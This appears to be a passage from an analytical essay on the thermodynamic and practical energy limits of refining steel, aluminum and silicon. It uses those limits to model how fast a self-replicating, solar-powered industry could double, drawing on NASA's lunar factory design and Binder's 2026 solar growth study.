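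Cost has stopped several heat-recovery systems that worked technically. One boiler design cooled steel slabs from 900 to 300 °C and made 0.32 GJ of steam per tonne. It cost about $25 million for a plant casting 2.2 million tonnes a year and would have paid for itself in six to eight years, though at least one steelworks, in Eisenhüttenstadt, Germany, installed one. Developers in Japan, Germany and Britain also designed equipment to recover 65 to 75% of the heat in blast furnace slag, but high investment costs kept it from being built, and work stopped at the end of the 1980s.

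Some obstacles are organizational. Slabs can go to the rolling mill while still hot only if the caster and the mill have matching capacities and schedules. Steelworks that sell some of their slabs have to let those cool.

### What the process fixes and what prices decide

The Gibbs floor is the only minimum that applies to every process. Each particular process has a higher minimum, because using carbon, running at high temperatures and releasing hot products all lose energy. The table shows both minimums for the main reactor in each route, excluding ore preparation. The process minimum assumes that the reactor leaks no heat, but it includes the heat carried away by the products and the energy in any unburned fuel in the gases. For the blast furnace, the fuel in the gas is counted as a credit instead.

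| Reactor | Ideal version ÷ Gibbs floor | Typical plant ÷ Gibbs floor |
|---|---|---|
| Blast furnace | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Aluminum cell with carbon anodes | 1.15 | 2.2 |
| Silicon arc furnace | 1.9 | 3.0 |

About half of the blast furnace's excess energy use, and nearly half of the silicon furnace's, is inherent in the process. Better equipment of the same kind can't remove this part, although a plant can recover some of it by using the hot products and gases. The aluminum cell's chemistry, by contrast, is close to ideal, and nearly all of its excess comes from the voltage needed to run fast and the heat that has to escape.

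Prices decide most of what remains: how large to make the cells, how much heat to recover and how thickly to insulate.

### The US Department of Energy's four bands

The US Department of Energy has tried to measure how much of the gap engineers could close. Its bandwidth studies place four levels of energy use on one scale:

- **Current typical** is what American plants used in 2010.
- **State of the art** is what they would use with the best equipment and practices available anywhere.
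- **Practical minimum** is what they would use if technologies under development succeeded.
- **Thermodynamic minimum** is the least energy required under ideal conditions.

Jamison and colleagues applied the scale to steel in 2015, and Das and colleagues to aluminum in 2017. Both used 2010 data, so their results are historical estimates. Converted to common units, they are:

| Step | Current typical (MJ/kg) | State of the art (MJ/kg) | Practical minimum (MJ/kg) | Thermodynamic minimum (MJ/kg) |
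|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blast furnace, per kg of hot metal | 13.3 | 12.9 | 11.1 | 9.8 |
| Alumina refining, per kg of aluminum | 20.1 | 13.6 | 5.4 | 1.0 |
| Aluminum electrolysis, without anode carbon | 54.4 | 42.1 | 28.5 | 21.6 |

Existing technology would close only 9% of the gap for blast furnaces, and technology under development would bring the total to 64%. For electrolysis, the corresponding figures are 37% and 79%. Unlike American smelters, American blast furnaces were already close to the best in the world.

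The "thermodynamic minimum" here differs from the Gibbs free energy minimum because the blast furnace figure includes the energy to melt the iron and dissolve carbon in it, and the electrolysis figure leaves out the energy in the carbon anode.

The aluminum figures look too optimistic. The state-of-the-art level is 11.7 kWh/kg, but Hydro's Karmøy line averaged 12.27 kWh/kg in its performance test. The practical minimum is 7.9 kWh/kg, which would leave less than 1 kWh/kg for heat loss in an otherwise ordinary cell, compared with about 6 kWh/kg today. Where Das and colleagues lacked published data, they used one author's own estimates. They also included carbothermic reduction among the candidate technologies without counting its extra carbon.

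The steel study has a similar weakness. Jamison and colleagues took developers' claimed savings at face value and, when several technologies competed, chose the one that used the least energy. Neither study accounts for cost. Both label the range between the practical and thermodynamic minimums "impractical," because no technology then under development could reach it.

### How fast the gap has closed

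Past improvement rates are another guide. The first five rows below come from de Beer and colleagues, and the others follow from figures given earlier. The starting point for world steel is de Beer and colleagues' estimate of 24 GJ per tonne.

| Process | Period | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Charcoal for pig iron, Britain | 1540–1760 | 0.5% |
| Coke for pig iron | 1760–1800 | almost 2% |
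| Coke for pig iron | 19th century | 1% |
| Coke for pig iron | 1950–1990 | 3.4% |
| Electricity for arc furnaces | 1965–1990 | 2.3% |
| Electricity for aluminum smelting | 1948–1999 | 0.7% |
| All energy for steel, world average | 1990–2024 | 0.4% |
| Electricity for polysilicon rods, China | 2018–2024 | 4.4% |

The fall in coke use after 1950 overstates the energy saved, because part of it came from sintering and pelletizing more of the ore, which also uses energy. The rate of improvement for world steel is uncertain because the two estimates use different methods and scrap's share of production changed. If the rate is right, energy use per tonne would take about 170 years to halve. Energy use for polysilicon, which is much further above its minimum, has fallen about ten times as fast.

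In 1998 the most efficient steel plants used 19 GJ of primary energy per tonne of rolled steel made from ore. De Beer and colleagues estimated that two technologies together could reduce this to 12.5 GJ. The first, smelting reduction, reacts ore with coal in a molten bath, without a coke oven and usually without a sinter plant. The second, strip casting, forms steel so thin that it needs little or no rolling. They expected both to be commercially available before 2020 and to spread over the following decades.

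More than 25 years later, worldsteel's average for the blast furnace route is 23.88 GJ, measured in nearly the same way. This doesn't show that the forecast was wrong, since the forecast was about the best new plants, but the main technology is late. HIsarna, a smelting reduction furnace of the efficient kind de Beer and colleagues had in mind, is still experimental.

They also expected the new plants to produce steel strip far more cheaply than existing ones, so high running costs can't have been the obstacle they foresaw. One likely cause, according to the Use Less Group, is that the world already has more capacity for making steel from ore than it will ever need. A company with a working blast furnace has little reason to replace it, even with something better.

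The forecast plant would still have used 1.9 times the Gibbs floor. Hot steel and slag would have carried away 2 to 2.5 GJ of the excess, and making oxygen would have taken another 1.2 GJ. De Beer and colleagues thought that recovering heat from the steel and slag could save up to 2.5 GJ more, but found nobody developing a way to recover it from steel above 800 °C.

The forecast that primary energy use for steel from scrap would fall from 7 to 3.5 GJ relied partly on power station efficiency rising from 40 to 60%. That rise would lower primary energy use without any change to the furnace.

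Fifteen years later, Worrell co-wrote a more pessimistic study with Gutowski, Sahni and others, *The Energy Required to Produce Materials* (2013). They asked whether the producers of steel, cement, paper, plastics and aluminum could halve their total energy use by 2050 while doubling their output, which would require a 75% cut in energy per tonne. They considered four technical strategies regardless of cost, beginning with using the best available technology everywhere. According to MIT News, even the most aggressive scenario cut it by only about 50%. That result combines five industries, some of which recycle much of their material, so it isn't a limit for any single process that starts from ore.

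### Would abundant engineering change this?

These forecasts all assume human engineers working at human wages. None covers the case where AI makes engineering cheap and plentiful, but they contain evidence both for and against the idea that this would bring plants closer to the minimum.

The case for a small effect is that the industry has already tried hard to save energy. Coking coal and other energy make up about a third of the cost of crude steel, according to *Industry 1.61803*, so steelmakers have long had a strong reason to use less. The paper puts the remaining potential savings across industry at no more than 27%, and says that achieving them would be slow and expensive. The Use Less Group finds few large gains left after 50 years of intense effort. The unbuilt slag boilers suggest that a lack of ideas wasn't the only obstacle, and more engineers can't remove a heat exchanger's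 need for surface area.

However, research on saving energy has been limited, so the savings from barely explored options are unknown. Jamison and colleagues report that most iron and steel companies spend less than 1% of their sales on research and development. De Beer and colleagues found hardly any research on recovering high-temperature heat from cast steel, although that heat was the plant's largest source of recoverable exergy. Das and colleagues expect that research now limited to models and calculations could eventually bring the practical minimum closer to the thermodynamic one.

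AI could also make the equipment cheaper, if machines did the design, construction and maintenance. By the square-root rule above, cells that cost a quarter as much would justify cutting resistive losses in half. Cheaper energy would justify larger losses, so the net effect depends on whether equipment costs or energy prices fall faster.

Some work would remain slow even with unlimited engineers. An anode that must last years in molten fluoride needs long tests, and so does a furnace lining. Simulation can reduce the number of candidates, but small errors in predicting corrosion can ruin a full-size cell. Running many tests in parallel would help more than running each one faster.

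With abundant engineering, the energy used to make steel and aluminum would therefore probably end up closer to twice the minimum than to the minimum itself. The iron cells described earlier would use about twice the minimum, which leaves room for a useful production rate. Solar-grade silicon could improve much more because its energy use starts much further above the minimum.

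## How energy per kilogram limits the doubling time

A growing industry needs energy for every kilogram of machinery it adds, so the energy per kilogram affects how fast the industry can double. In the simplest model, all the power plants, mines, furnaces and robots are one stock, measured by mass.

### The simplest model

Suppose each kilogram of the stock yields p watts for building more of it, and each new kilogram takes ε joules, from ore to finished machine. A stock of M kilograms then has pM joules to spend each second and adds pM/ε kilograms. Its growth rate is λ = p/ε, so

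doubling time = ln 2 × ε/p

The ratio ε/p is the time the stock needs to produce the energy it took to build. It is the energy payback time of the whole industry, not just of its power plants. Doubling takes 69% of that time (ln 2 is 0.69), because new machines contribute to growth as soon as they are finished.

Freitas and Zachary (1981), who designed a self-replicating factory for the Moon, show how much this helps. If each factory works alone and takes a year to build a complete copy of itself, the number of factories doubles every year. If all existing factories work together on the next one, the time to reach N factories is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N years, and the doubling time soon approaches 0.69 years. After ten years, the first method gives 512 factories and the second about 12,400.

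A rough estimate can use 100 MJ/kg for ε, which is between the 20.5 MJ/kg for steel and the 629 MJ/kg for solar wafers. If the stock yields 1 W/kg, it takes 3.2 years to produce the energy used to make it, and it doubles in 2.2 years. At 10 W/kg, it doubles in 80 days.

These figures assume that machines never stand idle and that nearly all output goes into more machines. If the machines ran only half the time, the doubling time would double. If a fifth of the output went to other uses, the doubling time would rise by 25%. Today's economies are far from both conditions, since many machines sit idle most of the time and consumers use most of the output. The model also assumes that ore, land and labor never run short.

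### Power plants and the machines they run

The value of p depends on two kinds of equipment. Let w be the power from each kilogram of power plant, and let k be the mass of new equipment that each kilogram of other machinery makes per second. If the industry builds just enough power plants to run its machinery, then

1/λ = ε/w + 1/k

The first term is the energy payback time of the power plants. The second is the time the other machinery needs to make its own mass.

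Suppose power plants yield 10 W/kg and making any equipment takes 100 MJ/kg. A power plant then needs 116 days to supply the energy for making its own mass of equipment. If the machinery also needs 116 days to make its own mass, the total is 232 days, and the industry doubles in ln 2 times the total, or 160 days. Halving the energy per kilogram halves only the power plants' 116 days, so the doubling time falls by a quarter, to 120 days.

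In this model, the first term's share of the total equals the power plants' share of the mass. Saving energy therefore has its full effect on growth only if power plants make up nearly all of the stock. In that case, energy limits growth and the simple formula with a fixed p applies. Otherwise, the formula overstates the benefit of saving energy.

Some energy savings also make the second term longer. Running smelting cells more slowly, for example, takes more cells for the same output.

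### How much of the energy goes to refining

Better refining reduces only part of ε. Let s be the share of ε that goes into turning ore into metal or pure silicon. If refining then uses g times less energy, ε falls to (1 − s) + s/g of its old value. With p fixed, the doubling time falls in the same proportion:

new doubling time ÷ old doubling time = 1 − s(1 − 1/g)

| Refining share s | g = 1.5 | g = 2 | g = 3 |
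|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.47 |

Steel, aluminum and metallurgical silicon have a headroom of about 3, so g = 3 means refining at the Gibbs floor. Refining at twice the floor, which is more realistic, means g = 1.5. At g = 1.5, an industry that now doubles in 80 days and spends half its energy on refining would double in 67 days. If refining took no energy, the industry would still need 40 days to double.

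The share s is uncertain because it depends on what the machines are made of and how much work goes into them after refining. At today's typical energy use, refining the materials for one kilogram of a hypothetical mix of 80% steel, 18% aluminum and 2% solar wafers takes 44.5 MJ, with 16.4 MJ going to the steel, 15.5 MJ to the aluminum and 12.6 MJ to the wafers. The wafers take more than a quarter of the energy even though they are only 2% of the mass.

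If ε is 100 MJ/kg, s is about 0.45, and shaping, assembly and electronics use the other 55 MJ/kg. If those steps use only 15 MJ/kg, s is 0.75. With ε at 100 MJ/kg, refining steel and aluminum at twice their minimum energies and making the wafers at the best-practice 410 MJ/kg would shorten the doubling time by 15%.

The energy used in later steps varies greatly between products. The physicist Damon Binder estimates in *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power* that forming and laminating the films would take only 8% of the energy needed to make a very thin solar panel. The share is probably far larger for computer chips, because they need many processing steps and weigh very little.

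### Why recycling helps little in fast growth

Recycling worn-out machines does little to lower ε while an industry is growing fast. Melting scrap takes about a sixth of the energy of making hot metal, but the machines wearing out were built when the industry was much smaller, so they supply only a small share of the metal it needs.

If machines last L years, those that wear out this year are the ones built L years ago. Production was then smaller by a factor of e^(−λL), so even with perfect collection, scrap can cover at most this share of new material:

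maximum scrap share = e^(−λL)

An industry that doubles every year doubles ten times during a ten-year machine life, so scrap from retired machines can supply at most 1/1,024, or about 0.1%, of the material the industry needs.

| Doubling time | Machines last 1 year | Machines last 3 years | Machines last 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 87% | 66% | 25% |
| 2.2 years | 73% | 39% | 4% |
| 1 year | 50% | 12.5% | 0.1% |
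| 80 days | 4% | less than 0.01% | practically none |

The metal in short-lived machines can be recycled sooner, but the industry also has to replace the machines sooner. If machines last one year and the industry doubles every year, half of all new machines only replace old ones. Building short-lived machines therefore makes sense only if they can be much lighter.

The same limit already affects ordinary economies. The University of Freiburg's *Growth of in-use stocks* (2017) names growth as one reason societies can't yet run on recycled material alone, because a growing stock needs extra material from primary production. *Is recycling "part of the solution"?* (Grosse, 2010) gives lead as an example. Lead production grew by 3.4% a year and the metal stayed in use for about seven years, so each year's output was 26% larger than the amount that could return as scrap. Lead producers recycled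 about 64% of the available scrap, but this covered only 51% of production.

Grosse measures the benefit of recycling as a delay, meaning how much later the cumulative use of ore reaches a given level. If an industry recycles a share r of its scrap, its need for ore is 1 − r × e^(−λL) of total production, and the delay is

delay = −ln(1 − r × e^(−λL)) ÷ λ

For lead this gives 21 years, the same as Grosse's result. Chinese steel output grew by almost 22% a year from 2003 to 2007, and Grosse finds that if such growth continued, recycling 80% of the scrap would delay ore use by only seven weeks. If output doubled every year and machines lasted ten years, perfect recycling would delay ore use by about 12 hours.

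Manufacturing offcuts are an exception, since they can return to the furnace within days. Recycling them reduces waste, but the industry has already spent the energy to refine that metal from ore. Old cars and buildings could supply a new machine industry with scrap at first, but ten doublings would multiply its demand by a thousand, and the supply of old scrap would not grow with it.

### NASA's lunar factory

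Engineers have designed self-replicating industries in some detail, and their designs show what determines ε and p. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes a 100-ton "seed" factory, designed at a 1980 NASA summer study, that would land on the Moon and build more of itself from lunar soil. The factory would have robots for mining and paving, a chemical plant, workshops, an assembly line and a roof of solar panels.

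According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), the designers assumed that the factory would copy itself in a year and then calculated that it would need 1.7 MW to do so. Their study therefore gives a rough estimate of the power machines would need to replicate in a year, but it is not evidence that they can.

The factory's 1.7 MW is 17 W/kg, or about 540 MJ over a year of operation for each kilogram built. This is more than five times the 100 MJ/kg assumed above. Freitas and Zachary call their numbers crude estimates and give a range of 0.47 to 11.5 MW, equivalent to 150 to 3,600 MJ/kg. Chemical processing uses 0.38 to 11 MW of this, which suggests a refining share of 0.8 or more for a factory that starts from ordinary soil.

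Even so, saving energy would speed up this factory only a little. *LMF Solar Canopy Power Supply*, an appendix to the NASA report, gives the mass of the solar roof as 22 tons, out of 100 for the whole factory. By the two-term formula above, halving the energy per kilogram would therefore shorten replication by only about 11%, because the other 78 tons would process material no faster than before. The design also has no power source for the lunar night, so the factory stands idle half the time and a year of work takes two calendar years.

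The choice of which elements to produce affects the doubling time far more than the efficiency of refining does. *LMF Chemical Processing Sector*, another appendix, estimates that a factory able to make all 84 elements that industry commonly uses would need 100 to 1,000 years to copy itself, because many of them are so rare in lunar soil that the factory would have to process enormous amounts of it. The designers reduced the list to 18 elements, which they thought could make replication up to a thousand times faster.

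Freitas and Zachary give a formula for the amount of soil needed. For each element,

R = O ÷ (E × I)

where O is the element's share of the finished machines, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction of it that the plant manages to extract. R is the number of kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine. If the plant extracts all the elements from the same soil, the element with the highest R determines how much it has to dig.

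On Earth, copper makes up around 60 parts per million of average rock. If machines were 1% copper and the plant extracted 90% of it, R would be about 185. Mines avoid this by digging where copper is already concentrated, but a system that runs on ordinary dirt can't, so it needs to use aluminum for its wires.

### Desert machines that run on dirt

The physicists Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt applied the same principle on Earth. In *Exponential Growth of Large Self-Reproducing Machine Systems* (1995), they proposed covering deserts with solar panels and small robots called auxons. According to Freitas and Merkle, the robots would be 10 to 30 cm long and run on a grid of electrified ceramic tracks, with about one robot for every 10 square meters. Some would dig up dirt, some would carry it to furnaces, and others would turn the products into more panels, tracks and robots. Freitas and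 Merkle give the doubling time as three to six months.

*Robot, Build Thyself*, Bass's article based on interviews with both physicists, gives a doubling time of six months and says a system the size of a football field could cover North America in ten years. These figures don't match, because that growth takes about 32 doublings, or 16 years at six months each. Doing it in ten years would require a doubling time of 3.7 months, which is still within the range that Freitas and Merkle report.

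At 100 MJ/kg, doubling in six months takes 4.4 W/kg and doubling in three months takes 8.8 W/kg. If solar panels yield an average of 40 watts per square meter over day and night, a system that doubles in six months can weigh at most 9 kg per square meter of panel, including the panels, tracks, furnaces and robots. A standard glass panel alone weighs about 11 kg per square meter. Glass and ceramics take much less than 100 MJ/kg to make, which raises the weight limit, but the panels would still have to be light.

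The furnaces separate the ten most common elements in dirt. Silicon first removes the oxygen from the oxides of iron, sodium, potassium and magnesium, and becomes quartz. Carbon then reduces the quartz back to silicon, and the aluminum oxide to aluminum, producing carbon monoxide. Hydrogen reacts with the carbon monoxide to recover the carbon and form water, which electricity splits to recover the hydrogen. Apart from dirt and energy, the cycle needs only an initial supply of silicon and carbon.

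These reactions need temperatures of up to 2,300 °C. Cryolite would let the aluminum step run much cooler, but it contains fluorine, and Lackner and Wendt wanted to avoid elements that are scarce in dirt. Bass writes that the heat is too expensive for industry, but that auxons would have plenty of solar energy.

That is true of a system that has stopped growing. A growing system could use the energy that goes into extra heat to build more machines, so hot furnaces are worthwhile only if the alternative uses even more energy. Heating a kilogram of rock to 1,800 °C takes roughly 2 MJ. A design with 1% copper needs 185 kg of rock per kilogram of machine, so heating alone would take 370 MJ/kg. Even common elements take a lot of energy to extract if the system discards the rest of the dirt. Dirt is about 5% iron, so a system that used only the iron would need 40 MJ of heat per kilogram of iron,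 twice the energy of today's blast furnace route. Lackner and Wendt therefore planned to use most of what they dug up.

High temperatures don't by themselves make the process inefficient. An ideal arc furnace uses 8.4 kWh per kilogram of silicon, and making the hydrogen to recover the carbon takes another 7 to 8 kWh. The total is about 57 MJ/kg, or 1.9 times the Gibbs floor, which is less than silicon plants use now. Using that silicon to reduce iron oxide is less efficient, because silicon binds oxygen much more tightly than iron does and the difference in energy is lost as heat. Each kilogram of iron requires 0.38 kg of silicon, which takes about 21 MJ to make. That is 3.3 times iron's floor and close to what steelmaking uses today.

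Real furnaces, especially small ones, would also lose heat through their walls, and the kilns for making new track are only half a meter wide. Freitas and Merkle mention that hydrogen leaks easily at 1,800 °C and could explode in air. They say other designers have preferred acid processes like the one in NASA's factory, which run cooler and waste less heat. But those processes need fluorine, which the plant would have to recycle with very small losses.

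### Whether larger systems must grow more slowly

Freitas and Merkle also compare the replication times of 126 species and nine artificial systems, most of which are only proposals. They find that replication time rises with the fourth root of mass, so an organism 10,000 times heavier takes about ten times as long to reproduce. They suggest that large machines without nanotechnology may therefore need months or years to replicate.

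The artificial systems are weak evidence for this rule. The trend line predicts ten years for a 100-ton factory, ten times what the NASA designers assumed. For a 20 kg auxon it predicts 14 months, about three times the 4.5 months that Freitas and Merkle list. The gaps look small on the chart only because it covers nearly 20 orders of magnitude in mass.

There is also a physical reason to doubt that the rule applies. Large animals use less energy per kilogram than small ones, so p falls and the doubling time rises as animals get bigger. But twice as many solar panels collect twice as much sunlight, so p stays the same as the industry grows, as long as there is land for the panels.

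## Growth of a solar-powered economy if refining reached its minimum

Damon Binder's June 2026 study of cheap power estimates how energy limits the growth of an economy in which robots and computers do all the work that people do now. It covers today's technology and a solar power system designed to copy itself as fast as possible. One version of that system uses materials made with the least energy thermodynamics allows (their Gibbs floors), so the study can be extended to estimate how refining at that minimum would affect growth.

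### Growth with today's technology

A year earlier, Davidson and Hadshar made a simpler estimate in *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), which they describe as a rough research note. American manufacturers add about $1 of value a year for every $2 of equipment and buildings they own, so about two years of added value could pay for a copy of everything they own. Davidson and Hadshar expect better management by AI to cut this time to a year or less.

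They also consider a humanoid robot that costs $100,000. If it worked day and night at twice the average worker's pace, it would do $240,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in five months. Building new factories for the robots would lengthen this to between one and two years, and cheaper labor would shorten it to about one year. They trust this method less than the other, and neither method treats energy separately.

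Binder does, using the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. From the 2017 tables and data on each industry's equipment, Binder calculates the fastest rate at which the economy could grow if it reinvested all its output. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, puts the result at roughly one doubling a year, or closer to two years per doubling if the economy gave up fossil fuels. The June study gets faster growth because it also leaves out equipment that exists only to serve human workers:

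| | Present-day energy mix | All-electric economy on solar power |
|---|---|---|
| Payback time of electricity generation | 0.08 years | 1.6 years |
| Maximum growth rate | 1.15 per year | 0.48 per year |
| Doubling time | 7 months | 17 months |

An industry's payback time here is the time its equipment needs to produce enough output to replace itself, including everything its suppliers use. The economy can't grow faster than one divided by the payback time of any industry in it. Solar power has a payback time of 1.6 years, which caps growth at 0.64 per year. Solar power limits growth because no other industry in Binder's list for the solar economy has a payback time above 0.08 years.

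Energy matters much less in the present-day mix. If energy were free, maximum growth would rise only from 1.15 to about 1.5 per year, and the doubling time would fall from 7.2 to 5.5 months. Perfect refining would save only part of the energy, so it would shorten the doubling time by less than seven weeks.

If energy were free, the solar economy would be nearly the same as the present-day one, so its doubling time would probably also fall to around 5.5 months. If everything instead took a third as much energy to make as it does now, the two-term formula from the previous section then gives a rough doubling time of 9 to 10 months, down from 17.

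### Polysilicon's share of an ordinary panel's payback

Binder puts the energy payback time of today's large solar plants at about a year, and polysilicon accounts for only a small part of it. A common panel contains 1.7 grams of silicon per watt of peak capacity. Purifying that much silicon took 338 kJ in an average Chinese rod plant in 2025, and making the metallurgical silicon for it takes another 167 kJ.

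At a sunny site, sunlight averages about 200 watts per square meter over day and night, a fifth of the level at which manufacturers rate their panels. Binder allows another 20% for dirt, heat and losses in the panel's wiring. Each watt of peak capacity therefore delivers 0.16 watts on average, or 13.8 kJ a day, so the payback time for polysilicon is

(338 + 167) ÷ 13.8 = 37 days

This is about a tenth of the year. At the Gibbs minimum, making the same silicon would take 52 kJ, which the panel would recover in four days. That would shorten the panel's energy payback time by about 9%. Growing and slicing the crystals accounts for 12 days of the year, and most of the rest comes from glass, frames, mounts, wiring and turning wafers into cells.

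### Is a one-year payback a hard limit?

In the online discussion of *The Industrial Explosion*, one reader argued that solar payback times of one to four years set a hard limit on how fast a solar-powered factory could copy itself. The reader put the payback time for wind turbines at about half a year, and said these figures leave out the energy storage that aluminum smelters and chip plants would need. Counting storage and the factory itself, the reader expected replication to take years.

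Another reader replied that no law of physics requires a payback time of a year instead of a day or two. Duckweed, a small floating plant, doubles about that fast on sunlight alone. The first reader mostly agreed, but noted that solar panels can't become much more efficient, so any large gain has to come from making them with less energy. Fragility would eventually limit this, because panels have to survive windstorms.

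The reply is right about the physics, and the original claim also overstates the limit for today's panels. Doubling takes only 69% of the payback time, so a one-year payback allows doubling in a little over eight months. However, the point about storage is sound, and duckweed is weak evidence for an industrial system because it doesn't have to store or transmit electricity.

### A solar system built for fast growth

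Binder's design replaces the glass panel with a plastic film that robots roll out on the ground and fasten with steel staples. The film contains two layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light strongly. The upper layer captures visible light and the lower one captures the infrared that passes through. Each layer absorbs about 99% of the light it can use, though it is only 0.5 µm thick, compared with 130 µm for a silicon wafer. Most of the rest of the film is plastic, with thin coatings of aluminum oxide to keep out moisture.

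The whole panel weighs about 100 grams per square meter, less than a hundredth of the weight of a standard glass panel. Binder assumes an efficiency of 25%, which gives an average output of 40 watts per square meter. The film takes 4.1 MJ per square meter to make and generates that much energy in 1.2 days.

Electricity for a growing industry also has to be available at night and often far from the panels. Binder's main case includes storage and 1,000 km of transmission:

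- **Cables and converters.** Copper cables carry the current to a converter at the center of each hectare, which raises the voltage for transmission.
- **Transmission line.** A line at ±500,000 volts needs 2.9 kg of aluminum wire and 13 kg of steel towers for each kilowatt it carries over 1,000 km. The aluminum takes more energy to make than the steel, despite weighing less than a quarter as much.
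- **Batteries.** Iron-air batteries turn iron oxide into iron when they charge and let it rust again when they discharge. They return only about 55% of the energy put into them, but their main ingredient is cheap iron ore. Building them takes 3.8 MJ for each megajoule they can deliver in one discharge.

The table converts Binder's energy figures into the number of days the system needs to supply that much energy. The panel's share is higher than the 1.2 days above because the system needs extra panels to offset losses in the batteries and the line.

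| Part of the system | Current material energies (days) | Gibbs floor (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Panels | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Cables, converters and transmission line | 6.6 | 2.3 |
| Batteries | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Total (before rounding) | 10.4 | 3.4 |

### Why thin, short-lived panels save more than better refining

Changing the design cuts the energy payback time from about a year to 10.4 days, a factor of 35, even though the new system includes storage and a long transmission line. Making every material with the minimum Gibbs energy would then cut it by another factor of three.

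The energy needed to make a square meter of panel is its mass times the energy per kilogram. Most materials take between 10 and a few hundred megajoules per kilogram to make, and the Gibbs free energy limits how far that can fall. Mass can also be reduced by making each layer thinner, until the layer no longer works. The film takes about 41 MJ per kilogram, twice as much as steel, but it generates that much energy in about a day because each square meter contains so little material.

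Ordinary panels are heavy mainly because they have to survive outdoors for 25 years. Long life is worth little in a fast-growing industry, because energy available now can go into equipment that multiplies many times before an old panel wears out. If an industry doubles every D days, a panel that lasts L days provides this share of the value of one that lasts forever:

1 − 2^(−L/D)

If the economy doubles every year, a panel that lasts one year is worth half as much as a permanent one. If it doubles every 13 days, the one-year panel is worth more than 99.9999% as much, so any material added to make it last longer is wasted. Panels can therefore be made light enough to allow fast growth, even if this shortens their lives.

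### Adding the factories

The 10.4-day figure excludes the energy needed to build smelters, workshops and trucks. If a factory runs for decades, this energy adds little to each unit of output. In a fast-growing industry, it adds more because most factories are new and have produced little so far.

Binder measures this with a breakeven time, how long a plant has to run before the energy passing through it equals the energy used to build it. For example, an aluminum smelting cell built to last a year takes 2.6 TJ to build, more than half of it for carbon blocks. The cell uses 62 TJ a year to make 810 tonnes of aluminum, so its breakeven time is 16 days.

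If a step adds t days to the payback time and its plant has a breakeven time of b days, then at a growth rate of λ per day the plant adds another t × b × λ days. The total payback time for all steps is T + Sλ, where T is the sum of the t values and S is the sum of t × b. Since the growth rate is one divided by the total payback time,

Sλ² + Tλ = 1

For the main case, Binder estimates a T of 10.4 days and an S of 154 days². This gives a λ of 0.054 per day and a doubling time of 13 days. The factories add 8.3 days to the payback time, almost as much as the power system does. Aluminum smelting cells account for 30% of S, more than any other plant.

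Delays slow growth further. Copper refining takes about a week, and a solar field finished at sunset produces nothing until morning. Most plants would take two to three weeks to build, even with unlimited robot labor. Aluminum cells and porcelain kilns could take up to five, because their linings crack if they heat up too quickly. Binder's results for four designs are:

| Design | T (days) | S (days²) | Doubling time (days) | Doubling time with delays (days) |
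|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power used on site, no storage | 1.7 | 77 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Power used on site, with storage | 4.3 | 66 | 7.3 | 10 |
| 1,000 km line, no storage | 12.3 | 443 | 19 | 23 |
| 1,000 km line, with storage | 10.4 | 154 | 13 | 16 |

Storage speeds up growth if the power line is long. Without storage, the line carries nothing at night and a large current at noon, so it needs about 2.5 times as much aluminum for the same average power and losses.

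### Growth with materials at the Gibbs floor

Binder gives T at the Gibbs floor but not S. If the factories keep the same mass and each kilogram of their materials also takes a third as much energy, S falls to about 51 days². The equation becomes

51λ² + 3.4λ = 1

The solution is λ = 0.11 per day, which is a doubling time of about 6 days. Cutting energy use threefold therefore roughly halves the doubling time rather than reducing it to a third. Faster growth leaves each factory less time to spread the energy used to build it over its output, which cancels part of the gain.

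Delays reduce the benefit further, because using less energy doesn't shorten the wait for sunrise or the time a furnace lining takes to heat up. Binder's 16-day result is consistent with average delays of 2.4 days for the power system's materials and about 12 days for the factories' materials. With the same delays, the doubling time would be about 9 days if refining used the minimum energy.

The 6-day figure assumes much more than perfect refining of iron, aluminum and silicon. In Binder's floor case, shaping metal, laminating film and making copper also take no energy. Copper's calculated floor is below zero because burning the sulfur in its ore releases energy, but that calculation leaves out digging and crushing about 200 tonnes of rock per tonne of copper.

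The next table shows how the doubling time in the main case, ignoring delays, changes as more materials reach their minimum energies.

| Materials at the Gibbs floor | T (days) | S (days²) | Doubling time (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.4 | 154 | 12.9 |
| Aluminum in the power system | 8.6 | 154 | 12.1 |
| Iron, aluminum and silicon | 7.2 | 103 | 10.0 |
| All materials, with free shaping and assembly | 3.4 | 51 | 6.3 |

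Aluminum smelting accounts for 3.0 of the 10.4 days of payback time, more than any other process. Cutting aluminum's energy from the 76 MJ/kg that Binder assumes to the minimum of 29 MJ/kg shortens the payback time by 1.8 days but the doubling time by less than one day. The row for all three elements assumes that the energy used to build factories falls by a third. That figure is uncertain because steel and aluminum account for only a quarter of the energy used to build a smelting cell, but probably much more for other machinery.

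Even the aluminum row is optimistic, because it assumes that more efficient smelting cells would be no heavier. In the earlier cell model, halving the current saves about 16 MJ per kilogram of aluminum but requires twice as many cells. T falls to 9.8 days, S rises to 200 days², and the doubling time grows from 12.9 to 13.8 days. Doubling the current would waste another 32 MJ per kilogram and leave the doubling time almost unchanged. An industry trying to grow as fast as possible would therefore have no reason to run its cells slowly to save energy.

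Moving factories next to the solar fields would help nearly as much as perfect refining. By Binder's figures, it would shorten the doubling time from 13 to 7.3 days without any change to refining.

### How reliable are the inputs?

The factory estimates are the least certain part of the calculation. Binder had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, work out the lightest plant that could do each of 36 jobs for a year and how long that plant would take to build, but nobody has built plants like these.

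Binder compared the ten most important industries in the design with today's. Most had breakeven times one to six times shorter than the existing industry's, but two had longer ones. The breakeven time for trucks was 19 times shorter because the design runs them around the clock. With as much equipment as today's industries have, Binder's doubling time rises from 13 days to 32. If all of the extra equipment is counted in S, a threefold cut in energy would shorten the 32 days to about 18.

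Some material figures also look too low:

- **Steel.** Binder uses 13 MJ/kg, but making steel from ore by the blast furnace route takes 20.5 MJ/kg even before rolling. The higher figure adds about 1.5 days to the payback time, mostly for transmission towers.
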